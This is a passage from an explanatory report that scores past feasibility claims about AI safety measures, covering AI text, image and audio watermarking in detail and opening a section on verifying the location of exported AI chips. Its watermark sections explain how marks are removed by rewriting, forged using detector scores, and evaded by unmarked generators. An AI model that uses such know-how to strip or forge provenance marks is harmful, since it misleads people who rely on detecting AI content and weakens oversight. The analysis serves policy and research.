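# The track record of feasibility claims about AI safety measures

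## What a feasibility claim says and how to score one

AI safety measures are technical tools, company practices and legal rules meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Some change the AI model itself, for instance by training it to refuse requests for help with weapons. Others work outside the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, or controls on the specialised chips that run it. Most of these measures are new, and several exist only as prototypes or proposals, so people who have to make decisions about them depend on judgements of feasibility.

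A feasibility claim is a statement that some actor can or cannot make a safety measure meet some standard by some date. Since 2022, researchers, companies, officials and lobbyists have made such claims, both positive and negative, with great confidence. Enough time has passed to check some of them, but doing so is hard, mostly because speakers tend to leave out details needed to judge whether the claims were right.

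### Why feasibility judgements matter

Research funding depends on feasibility claims. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) give researchers and research funders a catalogue of tools that could help governments oversee AI, including ways to check the location of chips and prevent the theft of models. They describe many of the tools as hypothetical and "make no claims about the feasibility of developing solutions". A funder who chooses a tool from the catalogue therefore has to judge whether developing it is feasible.

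Company promises also depend on feasibility claims. In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy. It committed the company to put matching safeguards in place if a model reached a given level of dangerous capability, and to pause development if it could not do so in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, including slow government action, the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a judgement that the safeguards for the higher levels "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". As an example, it cited analysts at the research organisation RAND, who had called the strictest of their five security levels for AI models "currently not possible". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, Anthropic dropped the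 pause commitment and turned some requirements, including RAND's second-strictest level, into recommendations for the whole industry. It did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has a separate section for the recommendations.

Lawmakers have begun to write the word "feasible" into legislation. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is "technically feasible". Companies that fall short risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress, would require location checks on exported AI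 chips, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. An amendment drafted in June 2026 keeps that phrase (US House of Representatives, 2026). What each measure requires therefore depends on a judgement about what is feasible.

### The five parts of a scorable claim

A claim that someone can later score has five parts: the measure, the standard it must meet, the threat model, the actor who must carry it out, and the date.

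A feasibility claim has to name a specific measure. "Marking AI content", for example, covers text, images, audio and video, and a method that works for photographs may be of little use for text.

Vague wording does the most damage when it describes the standard a measure must meet. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) examined the accuracy of old forecasts and found that many were too imprecise to judge. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 can be checked against measurements, but we can't score a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without knowing how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. People who argue about AI safety use similarly vague words, such as "works", "robust" and "secure". The choice of standard has become more important as developers combine safeguards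 in training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when one of them fails, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. A filter that stops nine attempts in ten is poor protection on its own but may be good as one of several safeguards.

The threat model describes the assumed opponent's skills, resources and access. Anthropic's current safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons mainly address people with "relatively modest resources and expertise". RAND's top security level concerns the most capable state institutions when they are most determined. Whether a company can protect its models has a different answer for each of these opponents.

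The actor matters because one party may be able to do what another cannot. Anthropic's doubts about the higher safeguards concern what a single company can do alone. RAND's analysts likewise expected their top level to need help from the national security community. A legal definition may leave the actor out. In its July 2026 guidelines on the marking rule, the European Commission (2026) calls technical feasibility "an objective notion", independent of any one provider's resources, so a small firm cannot argue that marking is infeasible because it lacks the engineers.

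Finally, some claims can never be proved false unless they include a date. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a prediction with no time limit can be confirmed if the event occurs, but never refuted by waiting. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not refute the warning that somebody will guess it, since it could still happen tomorrow. The date also determines which technology counts. The American chip bill ties feasibility to the day of enactment, whereas the Commission expects providers to keep adapting their methods as the state of the art advances.

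Anthropic's verdict on its own safeguards comes close to a complete claim. The company wrote that implementing its third safety level "did prove feasible", meaning that it put those safeguards in place on its own in May 2025, at reasonable cost, against opponents with modest resources. The standard is the weak part, because Anthropic wrote the requirements and judged whether it had met them, and putting a safeguard in place is less demanding than stopping every opponent of the stated kind.

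### A worked example: luggage locks

"Luggage locks do not work" is a feasibility claim with most of its parts missing, and the facts around it are mostly undisputed. In 2003 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) introduced luggage locks that its screeners can open with master keys. In 2015 lockpicking enthusiasts noticed photographs of the master keys in a newspaper article (The Intercept, 2015). A security researcher used more detailed images to make files for 3D printers, and several people showed that the plastic copies worked. *How thieves can unlock your luggage* (Laughlin, 2019), written for the consumer organisation Which?, reported that a printed key could potentially open the locks on almost any bag.

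The locks are easy to open without a key. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, sometimes picks his own because that is faster than looking for the key. Chris McGoey, a travel safety consultant, told The Intercept that the locks are "only one step above having no lock at all", especially on soft bags with zips.

To score the sentence, one fills in the missing parts. Here are two ways of doing so.

| Part | Against a casual thief | Against a professional |
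|---|---|---|
| Measure | TSA-recognised lock on a suitcase | The same |
| Standard | The thief does not get into the bag | The same |
| Threat model | Bare hands, a few seconds, no plan | A printed key or a pick, a couple of minutes |
| Actor | The traveller who fits the lock | The same |
| Date | Any time since 2015 | The same |
| "Luggage locks do not work" | Refuted | Borne out |

Changing only the threat model reverses the verdict, so two people could agree on every fact in the sentence and still disagree about it. The score against the casual thief is based on reasoning about his means, and settling it would require a count of thefts from locked and unlocked bags. He has no tool for the lock, and according to the TSA most travellers check in their bags unlocked, so an easier bag is usually within reach. McGoey's "one step" is a small step for a professional, but it may be all that a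 traveller needs against somebody trying zips.

### Technical feasibility, robustness and adoption

People also use "feasible" to describe separate properties of a measure. Technical feasibility is whether engineers can build the measure and whether it works when nobody is trying to defeat it. Robustness is whether it still works when someone is trying to defeat it. Adoption is whether the people who would have to use the measure do so, given cost, incentives and law.

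The TSA lock passes on technical feasibility because it holds a bag shut and screeners can open it without cutting it. It fails on robustness because anyone with a 3D-printed master key can open it too. If most bags were still unlocked at check-in twelve years after the lock's launch, it also does badly on adoption.

In its guidelines, the European Commission draws part of the same distinction for marks on AI content. Reliability concerns accuracy in "nominal conditions", while robustness covers both ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks. But the Commission uses "technically feasible" more broadly than this report does, applying it to all four of the law's requirements, including robustness.

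Problems with adoption can block a measure whose engineering is sound. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) found that every method it examined could meet the accessibility requirement. None could meet the interoperability requirement, which lets one company's detector read another company's marks, without agreement among the providers and with regulators, and no single company can engineer its way around that.

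An expert survey shows how easily a headline number can obscure the distinction. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures, including several from the cases below. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible, and the figure was 98% for input and output filters.

The instructions explain much of this near-unanimity. Respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. They could choose "Not feasible" instead of rating a measure's effectiveness, so the percentages appear to count everyone who did not choose that option. Respondents disagreed much more about effectiveness. Between 51% and 84% agreed that filters would reduce risk, depending on the type of risk. Only 7.9% of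 respondents worked in industry, where most of these measures would have to be put into practice, and Uuk and colleagues warn that practical views on feasibility may be missing. The survey is good evidence that few specialists saw a basic scientific obstacle to any of the 27 measures, but it provides little evidence about whether companies would use them.

### Five verdicts

The cases below use five verdicts:

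- Borne out: events up to December 2026, or up to the speaker's own date if that came earlier, matched the claim on its own terms.
- Refuted: events contradicted the claim on its own terms.
- True of a different question from the one at issue: the claim holds, but for another standard, opponent or actor than the one the decision turned on. When the master keys leaked, the TSA replied that this created no threat to aviation security. That may well be right, but travellers had bought the locks against theft, and the agency had earlier told them that the locks "will prevent anyone from removing items" from their bags.
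- Overtaken by events: the claim fitted the facts when the speaker made it, and a later technique, attack, law or change in the market removed the conditions it relied on. Before the leak, one could fairly have said that few people outside the TSA and the lock industry had a master key.
- Still open: the date has not arrived, or the evidence does not settle the matter.

An undated prediction that has not yet come true counts as open. When a speaker combines claims about technical feasibility and adoption in one sentence, each claim can receive its own verdict.

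### The limits of scoring in hindsight

Anyone who picks old claims to score already knows how they turned out, and that can bias the choice. Muehlhauser noticed this in arguments about long-range forecasting, where believers list a few forecasts that look prescient and skeptics list a few that failed badly. Memory probably adds another bias. Opponents and reporters like to quote a flat "impossible", while a colleague's "probably not within two years, unless the hardware changes" is easy to forget. The surviving record may therefore make the whole debate look more reckless than it was. Few speakers attached a probability to their claims, so a wild guess and a near-certainty can look alike on paper.

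Feasibility claims also affect what people go on to build. Anthropic intended its 2023 policy as a "forcing function", and reports that having to comply led it to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous content, so believing that the safeguards were achievable helped make them achievable. The reverse can happen when a funder or company hears that something is impossible and stops trying. Doubt doesn't always have this effect. Anthropic doubted that it could reach the highest security levels alone, but it also set itself the goal of starting "moonshot" research on information security. In such cases nobody can observe what would have happened if the claim had not been made.

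The most serious limit on scoring is that some outcomes leave no trace. If a thief copies a file, the owner may never learn of the theft because the original is still there. Herley describes a general asymmetry in which a system's failure shows that it is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure. A system with no known weakness may have one that nobody has found yet.

Pessimistic claims about robustness are easier to confirm than optimistic ones. One public break is enough to prove a pessimist right, while an optimist can only point to a period without reported breaks. A stated date helps because a prediction like "someone will break this by 2026" can turn out to be wrong. Even then, the reliability of the score depends on how likely it is that someone would have noticed and reported a break.

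### The eight cases

The following sections examine eight measures that met two conditions: since 2022, someone influential had made a confident public claim about whether the measure could work, and by December 2026 there were tests, products, laws or attacks to compare with that claim. The measures were selected by judgement, so they can show how feasibility claims go right or wrong, but not how often such claims do either.

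Watermarking, the first of the eight measures, hides a statistical pattern in AI output that the holder of a key can detect. Location verification checks where an AI chip is after its sale. Reporting rules for training compute rely on counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Weight protection safeguards a model's learned numbers, which let anyone with a copy run the model. Audits look inside a model for hidden goals. Misuse classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers. In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that a program meets its written specification.

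## Watermarking AI-generated text, images and audio

A watermark lets the company behind an AI model recognise the model's output later, for instance in a student's essay or a stranger's news post. In 2023 several groups of researchers published proofs that many people took to mean that marking AI text was hopeless. By December 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all had text watermarks in their products, and European law required AI companies to mark text. The proofs are still valid, but they apply when someone tries to remove the mark, and the companies designed their marks for text that people pass on more or less unchanged.

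### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey", and readers hardly care which. Text watermarks hide their pattern in thousands of such draws.

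In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed replacing the random numbers used to choose each token with numbers that only look random. A function takes a secret key and the last few tokens, and assigns every candidate token a number r between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 0.5 and the function gives them 0.9 and 0.6, the exponent is 2, the values are 0.81 and 0.36, and the software picks "overcast". The numbers change with the preceding tokens, and over many contexts each word is picked half the time. In general, each token is picked as often as the model's probability for it implies, so a reader without the key sees the model's usual mix of words.

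To test a passage, the key holder recomputes r for each token and adds up the values of −ln(1 − r). *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) sets out this procedure formally. Text written without the key averages 1 per token, because its tokens are unrelated to the key. Marked text scores higher, because the rule favours tokens with a large r. If every token were an even choice between two candidates, marked text would average 1.5 per token. A marked passage of 200 tokens would then score about 300, compared with about 200, give or take 14, for an unmarked one.

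Real text limits which words a model can choose. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits, so that word carries no watermark signal. Facts, sums and computer code therefore carry a weaker watermark than essays do.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a scheme in 2023 that is easier to check by hand. At each step, the key and the previous token split the vocabulary at random into a "green list" and a "red list". The software then raises the probabilities of the green tokens a little before the draw. This does change the model's mix of words, unlike Aaronson's rule. The detector counts green tokens and computes

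z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and G is the number of green tokens found. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over what chance would produce, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

If half the vocabulary is on the green list, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green tokens by chance. If the detector finds 130, then z = 30/√50, or about 4.2, and unmarked text would score that high roughly once in 90,000 passages. A 50-token passage with the same 65% share of green tokens has a z of only 2.1, which unmarked text reaches about once in 60 passages.

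Changing one word spoils the test for that word and the next, because each token's list depends on the token before it. If an editor replaces a quarter of the 200 tokens at random, only about 56% of neighbouring pairs stay intact, so the surplus shrinks from 30 to about 17 and z falls to 2.4. Schemes that use several preceding tokens lose their signal even faster.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses words by a knockout tournament. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) describes how each candidate token gets a score that looks random, then candidates meet in pairs and the higher score advances until one token is left. Google DeepMind tested the effect on quality by serving watermarked text to some users of its Gemini chatbot. According to Anthropic, the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant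 difference between watermarked and unwatermarked text.

### The impossibility proofs of 2023

In March 2023 Vinu Sadasivan and colleagues, also at Maryland, published *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* and concluded that reliable detection would be impossible in the long run. Their argument uses the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. This is the largest gap, over all possible sets of texts, between the chance that a human's text falls in the set and the chance that the model's does. TV is 0 if humans and the model produce each text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

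A detector in effect picks out a set of texts to flag. The share of AI texts it catches can therefore exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. Researchers often sum up a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random AI text as more suspicious than a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Adding up the limit on the catch rate across all possible false alarm rates gives

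AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between human and AI text is 0.2, the best possible detector has an area under the ROC curve of at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. If it can wrongly flag no more than 1% of human texts, it catches at most 21% of AI texts.

The inequality holds for any two sources. The pessimistic conclusion also assumes that TV will shrink as models get better at imitating people. A watermark avoids this by keeping marked text and human text far apart for someone with the key, even when they read alike, so the bound permits nearly perfect detection. Sadasivan and colleagues extended the pessimistic conclusion to watermarked text by supposing that somebody has another model rewrite it. Detection then depends on how far the rewritten text is from human writing, and they assumed that the rewriting keeps the meaning and leaves little of the mark.

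Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied within weeks in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They pointed out that the TV in the bound is the distance for one sample, and that the distance rises towards 1 as the detector gets more samples. If a phrase appears in 60% of a model's sentences and 40% of human ones, and nothing else separates them, the TV is 0.2 and a single sentence is weak evidence of who wrote it. But in 200 independent sentences, the phrase appears about 120 times if the model wrote them and about 80 times if people did, with a standard deviation of about 7. A cutoff at 100 therefore classifies more than 99% of such collections correctly.

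The simple version of that reply assumes independent samples. Sentences from one essay are not independent, although Chakraborty and colleagues extended the result to some forms of dependence. The reply also assumes that some difference remains in each sample. More text helps a detector find a faint signal, but not if a rewrite has removed the signal entirely, and a two-sentence product review doesn't contain enough text.

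The most general negative result is *Watermarks in the Sand*, which Hanlin Zhang and colleagues published in November 2023. They called a watermark "strong" if no attacker with limited computing power could erase it without noticeably lowering the quality of the output, and proved that no such watermark exists under two assumptions. The attacker must be able to tell whether an altered response is still good, and must be able to make small changes that usually preserve quality and can eventually lead to most of the other good responses. To avoid false alarms, the detector must leave most good unmarked responses unflagged, so an attacker who makes enough of these changes will probably reach a good response that it doesn't flag. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the scheme.

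Both assumptions are plausible for ordinary prose, and become more so as attackers get access to better models. But Zhang and colleagues ruled out only strong watermarks. It may still be possible to make a "weak" watermark, which has to survive only a stated list of changes, such as light editing or the deletion of a few sentences.

### Detecting AI text without a watermark

Sadasivan's theorem applies most directly to detectors that have no key and rely on style alone. Early results fitted it well. In January 2023 OpenAI released a classifier that caught 26% of AI-written texts in the company's own test and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. At those rates, if a chatbot had written 20 of 100 essays, the classifier would have caught about five of them and wrongly flagged about seven of the 80 written by people. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. In guidance for teachers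 later that year, the company answered the question of whether AI detectors work with "In short, no".

Detectors then got much better. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on passages of many lengths and genres. The best, Pangram, missed almost no AI text and flagged almost no human text, and it stayed accurate when they ran the AI text through a tool sold for disguising it. AI text contains recurring patterns that a trained classifier can detect. Anthropic notes that AI models in general seem to produce many sentences built on "this isn't X, it's Y" and use "quietly" more than one might expect.

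This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the gap between human and AI writing has turned out to be larger, or slower to shrink, than the pessimists expected. The gap may not last, since developers can train the habits out, and one disguising tool is a weak test of what a determined person could do. A watermark has the advantage of not depending on the model writing badly or oddly.

### The watermark that OpenAI kept back

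OpenAI had a prototype of Aaronson's scheme while it was telling teachers that detectors did not work. In August 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had finished a text watermark and had argued internally for about two years over whether to release it. According to internal documents, the mark was 99.9% effective when there was enough new text. In a company survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI marked its text and a rival did not. According to the newsletter God of Prompt, the Journal's account also included worries about false positives.

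The 99.9% figure is hard to assess because it came without a stated text length, false alarm rate or amount of editing. OpenAI's public comment that month was more specific. The company called the method highly accurate, even against local changes such as paraphrasing, but less robust when somebody translated the whole text or had another model reword it. It also worried that marking could stigmatise people who use AI to help write in a second language. OpenAI therefore had a measure that worked well enough technically, but held it back mostly because of concerns about adoption.

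### The European marking rule

European law changed providers' commercial incentives by requiring all of them to mark AI-generated content at the same time. The AI Act's marking rule, Article 50(2), has applied since 2 August 2026. Its four requirements apply only "as far as this is technically feasible", so how much it requires depends on the state of the art. Systems already on the European market had until 2 December to comply (Ball 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

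The Commission ordered separate studies of text, of audio, and of images and video to find out what was feasible, and released them in May 2026 as *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content*. Giovanni Puccetti of Italy's National Research Council, who wrote the study on text, concluded that existing methods come close to meeting each of the legal requirements but that no single method meets them all, as Souverain had found six months earlier.

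Part of the trouble is that the requirements conflict. A watermark that survives heavy editing also survives malicious editing, so someone can change a passage to say something vile and the provider's mark will still be in it. Signed metadata, a digitally signed note attached to a file, is very hard to forge but easy to remove. Using both doesn't fully solve the problem because, as the European Commission's text study points out, a forger can delete the signed note and then alter the watermarked words.

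Watermarking is even harder for models with public weights. The software that draws each token applies the marks described above, and anyone who runs a model on their own computer controls that software and can also retrain the model.

The Commission set out practical steps for following the rule in a voluntary Code of Practice. The final version came out on 10 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), and companies signed it in July. Some accounts date the Code to June and others to July. Anthropic counted about 190 signatories.

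The Code asks providers for at least two layers of marking, normally metadata and an invisible watermark, and for regular testing against new attacks. Providers must also forbid users to remove the marks on purpose. The Code makes free public detectors the default but allows restricted access for watermarks in free-form text. In *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Paul Friedl objects that the Code pays too little attention to malicious actors, who can strip the marks or use a system that never adds any. He argues that detectors that look for traces of AI without a watermark may be the only remedy against these actors. The Code leaves such detectors optional because they are still unreliable.

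### What the companies built

Anthropic announced its text watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, on 14 August 2026. The company marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to Europe. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark also covered older Claude models by early December, but six of them may not carry it reliably when a developer changes the sampling settings.

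Anthropic has been fairly open about the limits of its watermark. Its detector estimates how likely it is that Claude helped produce a text, but cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Short passages don't contain enough text for a reliable estimate. The detector probably won't detect a few commas Claude corrected in someone's own essay, but a translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* points out that this could be awkward for press offices, whose human-written releases could end up with an AI watermark after Claude translates or tidies them. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but that rewriting every word will.

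OpenAI followed on 5 October with a new scheme called textGrain. In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding words determine each choice, so a user who repeats a prompt may get the same answer. In textGrain, the key only changes the probabilities. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical paper, gave an example in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper. If the model is equally likely to choose "warm" or "cold", half of all possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. The odds are still even when averaged over all keys, and the choice remains partly random under any one key. OpenAI limits how much of the randomness the key may remove.

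This variety makes the mark harder to find. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, worked out when any test could find a mark in heavily edited text. They assumed that in a text of n tokens, the mark survives on a fraction n^(−p) of the tokens and the model's uncertainty about each token is n^(−q). As texts grow longer, an Aaronson mark stays detectable if 2p + q is below 1. The basic form of textGrain has to meet a stricter condition, with p + q below 1/2.

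In a text of 10,000 tokens where the mark survives on 10% of them and the model was about 94% sure of each word, p = 0.25 and q = 0.3. At those values, the theorem implies that the Aaronson mark can be detected and textGrain can't, but the theorem is about ever longer texts, so it is only a rough guide at any particular length. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also built a toy scheme that keeps as much randomness as textGrain and can be detected where textGrain can't, so the loss of detectability comes from OpenAI's particular design.

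In OpenAI's tests, its text watermark was easier to detect in longer passages and harder to detect after editing. A detector set to flag 1% of unmarked passages found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. It did substantially worse on mathematics. In a test on 400-token passages, detection fell from 92% to 66% when OpenAI swapped 10% of the words for synonyms, and to 17% when it swapped 25%. A school that checked 1,000 honest essays at the 1% setting would get about ten false alarms.

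Later designs may do better. On 2 December the French company Mistral published *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a watermark and detector that found 91–95% of watermarked 256-token outputs while flagging 0.1% of unmarked text. In Mistral's tests it beat both SynthID-Text and textGrain. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported that textGrain matched or beat every scheme it tried, including SynthID-Text. Each company was testing its own scheme, so a reliable ranking will probably require independent tests.

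Companies differ in which users' text they watermark. OpenAI is making watermarking the default for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union and offers it as an option to developers elsewhere. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations". Google started earlier and has used SynthID on Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*.

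### Who can check for the mark

As of early December 2026, no publicly available detector could check text for any of these three companies' marks. Anthropic's text detector was in private preview for groups such as regulators, news organisations, fact-checkers and researchers, and for some businesses with their own legal duties. OpenAI approved researchers and expert organisations for access case by case. Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on 7 October, but the site checked only photos, video and audio (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*).

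The usual reason for keeping watermark detectors secret is that an attacker could keep altering a text until a public detector stopped flagging it. Milis and colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland measured how much access to a detector would help an attacker. It helped attackers remove watermarks only when they wanted to change very little of the text, since plain rewording already removed the marks with less loss of quality. Forgery was the bigger danger, because an attacker who can see a detector's detailed scores can plant a company's watermark in text that its model didn't generate.

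One proposed defence against forged watermarks is to use two keys and publish only one. A forger who works against the public detector raises the public score more than the private one, and the company can spot the mismatch. In the proposers' tests, this caught most of the strongest forgeries. The case for keeping text detectors entirely private is therefore weaker than companies have assumed, although a detector that returns detailed scores carries real risks.

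Secrecy also makes watermarks less useful. Each company has its own key, so a teacher with access to Anthropic's detector can't use it to identify text from ChatGPT. Puccetti suggested a central website that would pass a text to every participating provider's detector. This would need the companies' cooperation but hardly any new science.

### Scoring the text claims

The table scores each claim twice, once for "cooperative use", where nobody tries to remove the mark or disguise the text, and once for a "determined remover", who is willing to rework the text thoroughly.

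| Claim | Cooperative use | Determined remover |
|---|---|---|
| A keyed watermark can identify a model's text without harming its quality (Aaronson; Google DeepMind) | Borne out for long passages with free word choice | Refuted: thorough rewriting removes the mark |
| AI text cannot be reliably detected (Sadasivan and colleagues) | True of a different question: unaltered marked text is far from human text for anyone with the key | Borne out for watermarks; still open for detectors of style |
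| No strong watermark is possible (Zhang and colleagues) | True of a different question: a weak watermark is enough | Borne out |
| Longer samples restore detection (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Borne out: 80% at 200 tokens, 95% at 400 | True of a different question: length cannot restore a signal that is gone |
| Detectors without a watermark do not work (OpenAI, 2023) | Overtaken by events: better classifiers | Still open |
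| OpenAI's unreleased watermark is 99.9% effective | Still open: OpenAI never released it for testing | Refuted by OpenAI's own account of rewording |

OpenAI's fear that watermarking would drive users away is a claim about adoption, so it needs a separate score. The fear no longer applies in the European Union, because the law now binds OpenAI's rivals too. Elsewhere the claim is unresolved, but Anthropic is now the company that could lose users. In the United States, Anthropic marks text by default and OpenAI does not, so any users who dislike watermarks have a reason to leave Claude for ChatGPT.

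### Images, audio and video

An image has far more room for a watermark than a paragraph does. Software can slightly change millions of pixel values without visible effect, and can repeat the pattern so that part of it survives if the rest is lost. Google DeepMind designed SynthID's marks to remain readable after cropping, compression, filtering or a screenshot, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining SynthID*. But OpenAI, which uses SynthID on its own images, warns that compression, cropping and format changes may degrade a watermark, and that its checker may miss very short or heavily altered audio clips.

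In 2023, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues published *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*. They assumed that a watermark must change the pixels very little to stay invisible, and showed that an attacker with an image-generating model can then produce a near-identical picture in which no detector can reliably find the watermark. The proof doesn't cover watermarks that alter a picture's content or layout, because these change many pixels by a lot.

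In a public contest at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, the winning team removed about 95% of the watermarks from images with little loss of quality. The organisers used watermarks from the research literature, so the figure doesn't apply directly to a company's secret system, but it shows how weak a watermark can be against skilled, motivated attackers. In 2025 Yizhu Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarks against 22 kinds of alteration, and none withstood them all.

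For files, companies also use the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software attaches a signed record of where the file came from and which tools changed it. Anyone can read the record with free software, and the signature exposes tampering, so C2PA is more informative than a watermark and easier to check. But the record is stored alongside the image, so a screenshot does not include it. Uploading the file to a website or converting it to another format may also remove the record, even when nobody means to hide anything.

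OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to images from its DALL-E 3 generator in 2024, and in May 2026 it started adding SynthID watermarks too. The watermark can survive a screenshot that removes the metadata, but the metadata can include details that the watermark can't hold.

SynthID has spread beyond Google. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. Google's public website can already detect watermarks from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and is due to add Apple's. Several large companies have thus arranged shared detection for images, which does not yet exist for text.

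On the same two tests, the claim that invisible image marks can be removed holds when someone is determined to remove them, at least for the research systems that people have been able to attack. It doesn't address cooperative use, because ordinary sharing involves no such attack. The claim that SynthID survives everyday handling looks right for many common edits, but OpenAI's own warnings about compression and cropping leave it unsettled as a general claim. A C2PA note remains usable while the file stays intact, but it is not protected against deliberate removal. Someone planning a deception can avoid all of these marks by using a generator that doesn't add them.

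## Tracking where AI chips are after they are sold

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China and several other countries, but its officials cannot reliably tell where a chip ends up after it leaves the country, and smugglers take advantage of this. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts press reports of a market vendor in Shenzhen arranging a shipment worth over $100 million, and of a deal that sent more than 8,000 chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

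Location verification is a proposed remedy in which a chip helps to prove roughly where it is. By December 2026 Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, was using a tool of this kind on more than 100,000 of them. Nine months earlier, its trade association had called the idea "potentially infeasible". As with watermarks, much of the disagreement arises because people have different opponents in mind. It is fairly easy to locate the chips of a customer who cooperates, but a smuggler can leave the chips disconnected.

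### How a timed reply limits the distance

The leading method uses the speed of light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet and times how long the reply takes. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The landmark then checks the signature to confirm that the right chip answered. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

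Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the round trip takes T milliseconds, the signal spent at most half of that on the way out, so the chip's distance from the landmark in kilometres is at most

D = 200 × T/2 = 100T

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km. It may be much closer, because cables take indirect routes, routers delay traffic and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the limit, so delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is.

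*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of a Japanese company that buys a controlled chip when the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, its signal takes about 4.7 milliseconds each way, so it must be within 933 km of Osaka. That rules out China. It doesn't quite rule out North Korea, but the country's internet connections are so poor that such a quick reply from there is very unlikely. If the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes about 24 milliseconds each way, so the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka, which includes much of China. The slow reply gives investigators a reason to ask about the chip, because the owner has failed to show that it is outside China, but it doesn't prove that the chip is there.

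Showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country is much easier than finding its exact location. Kuala Lumpur, for example, is about 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so any chip that replies to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 18 milliseconds is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. IAPS estimated that several dozen landmarks would be enough for the whole world, mostly in East Asia and Eastern Europe, where permitted and forbidden places lie close together. The hardest cases are pairs such as Gdansk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia, which are only about 100 km apart. A chip's reply to a landmark in Gdansk must arrive within a millisecond to show that the chip is not in Kaliningrad.

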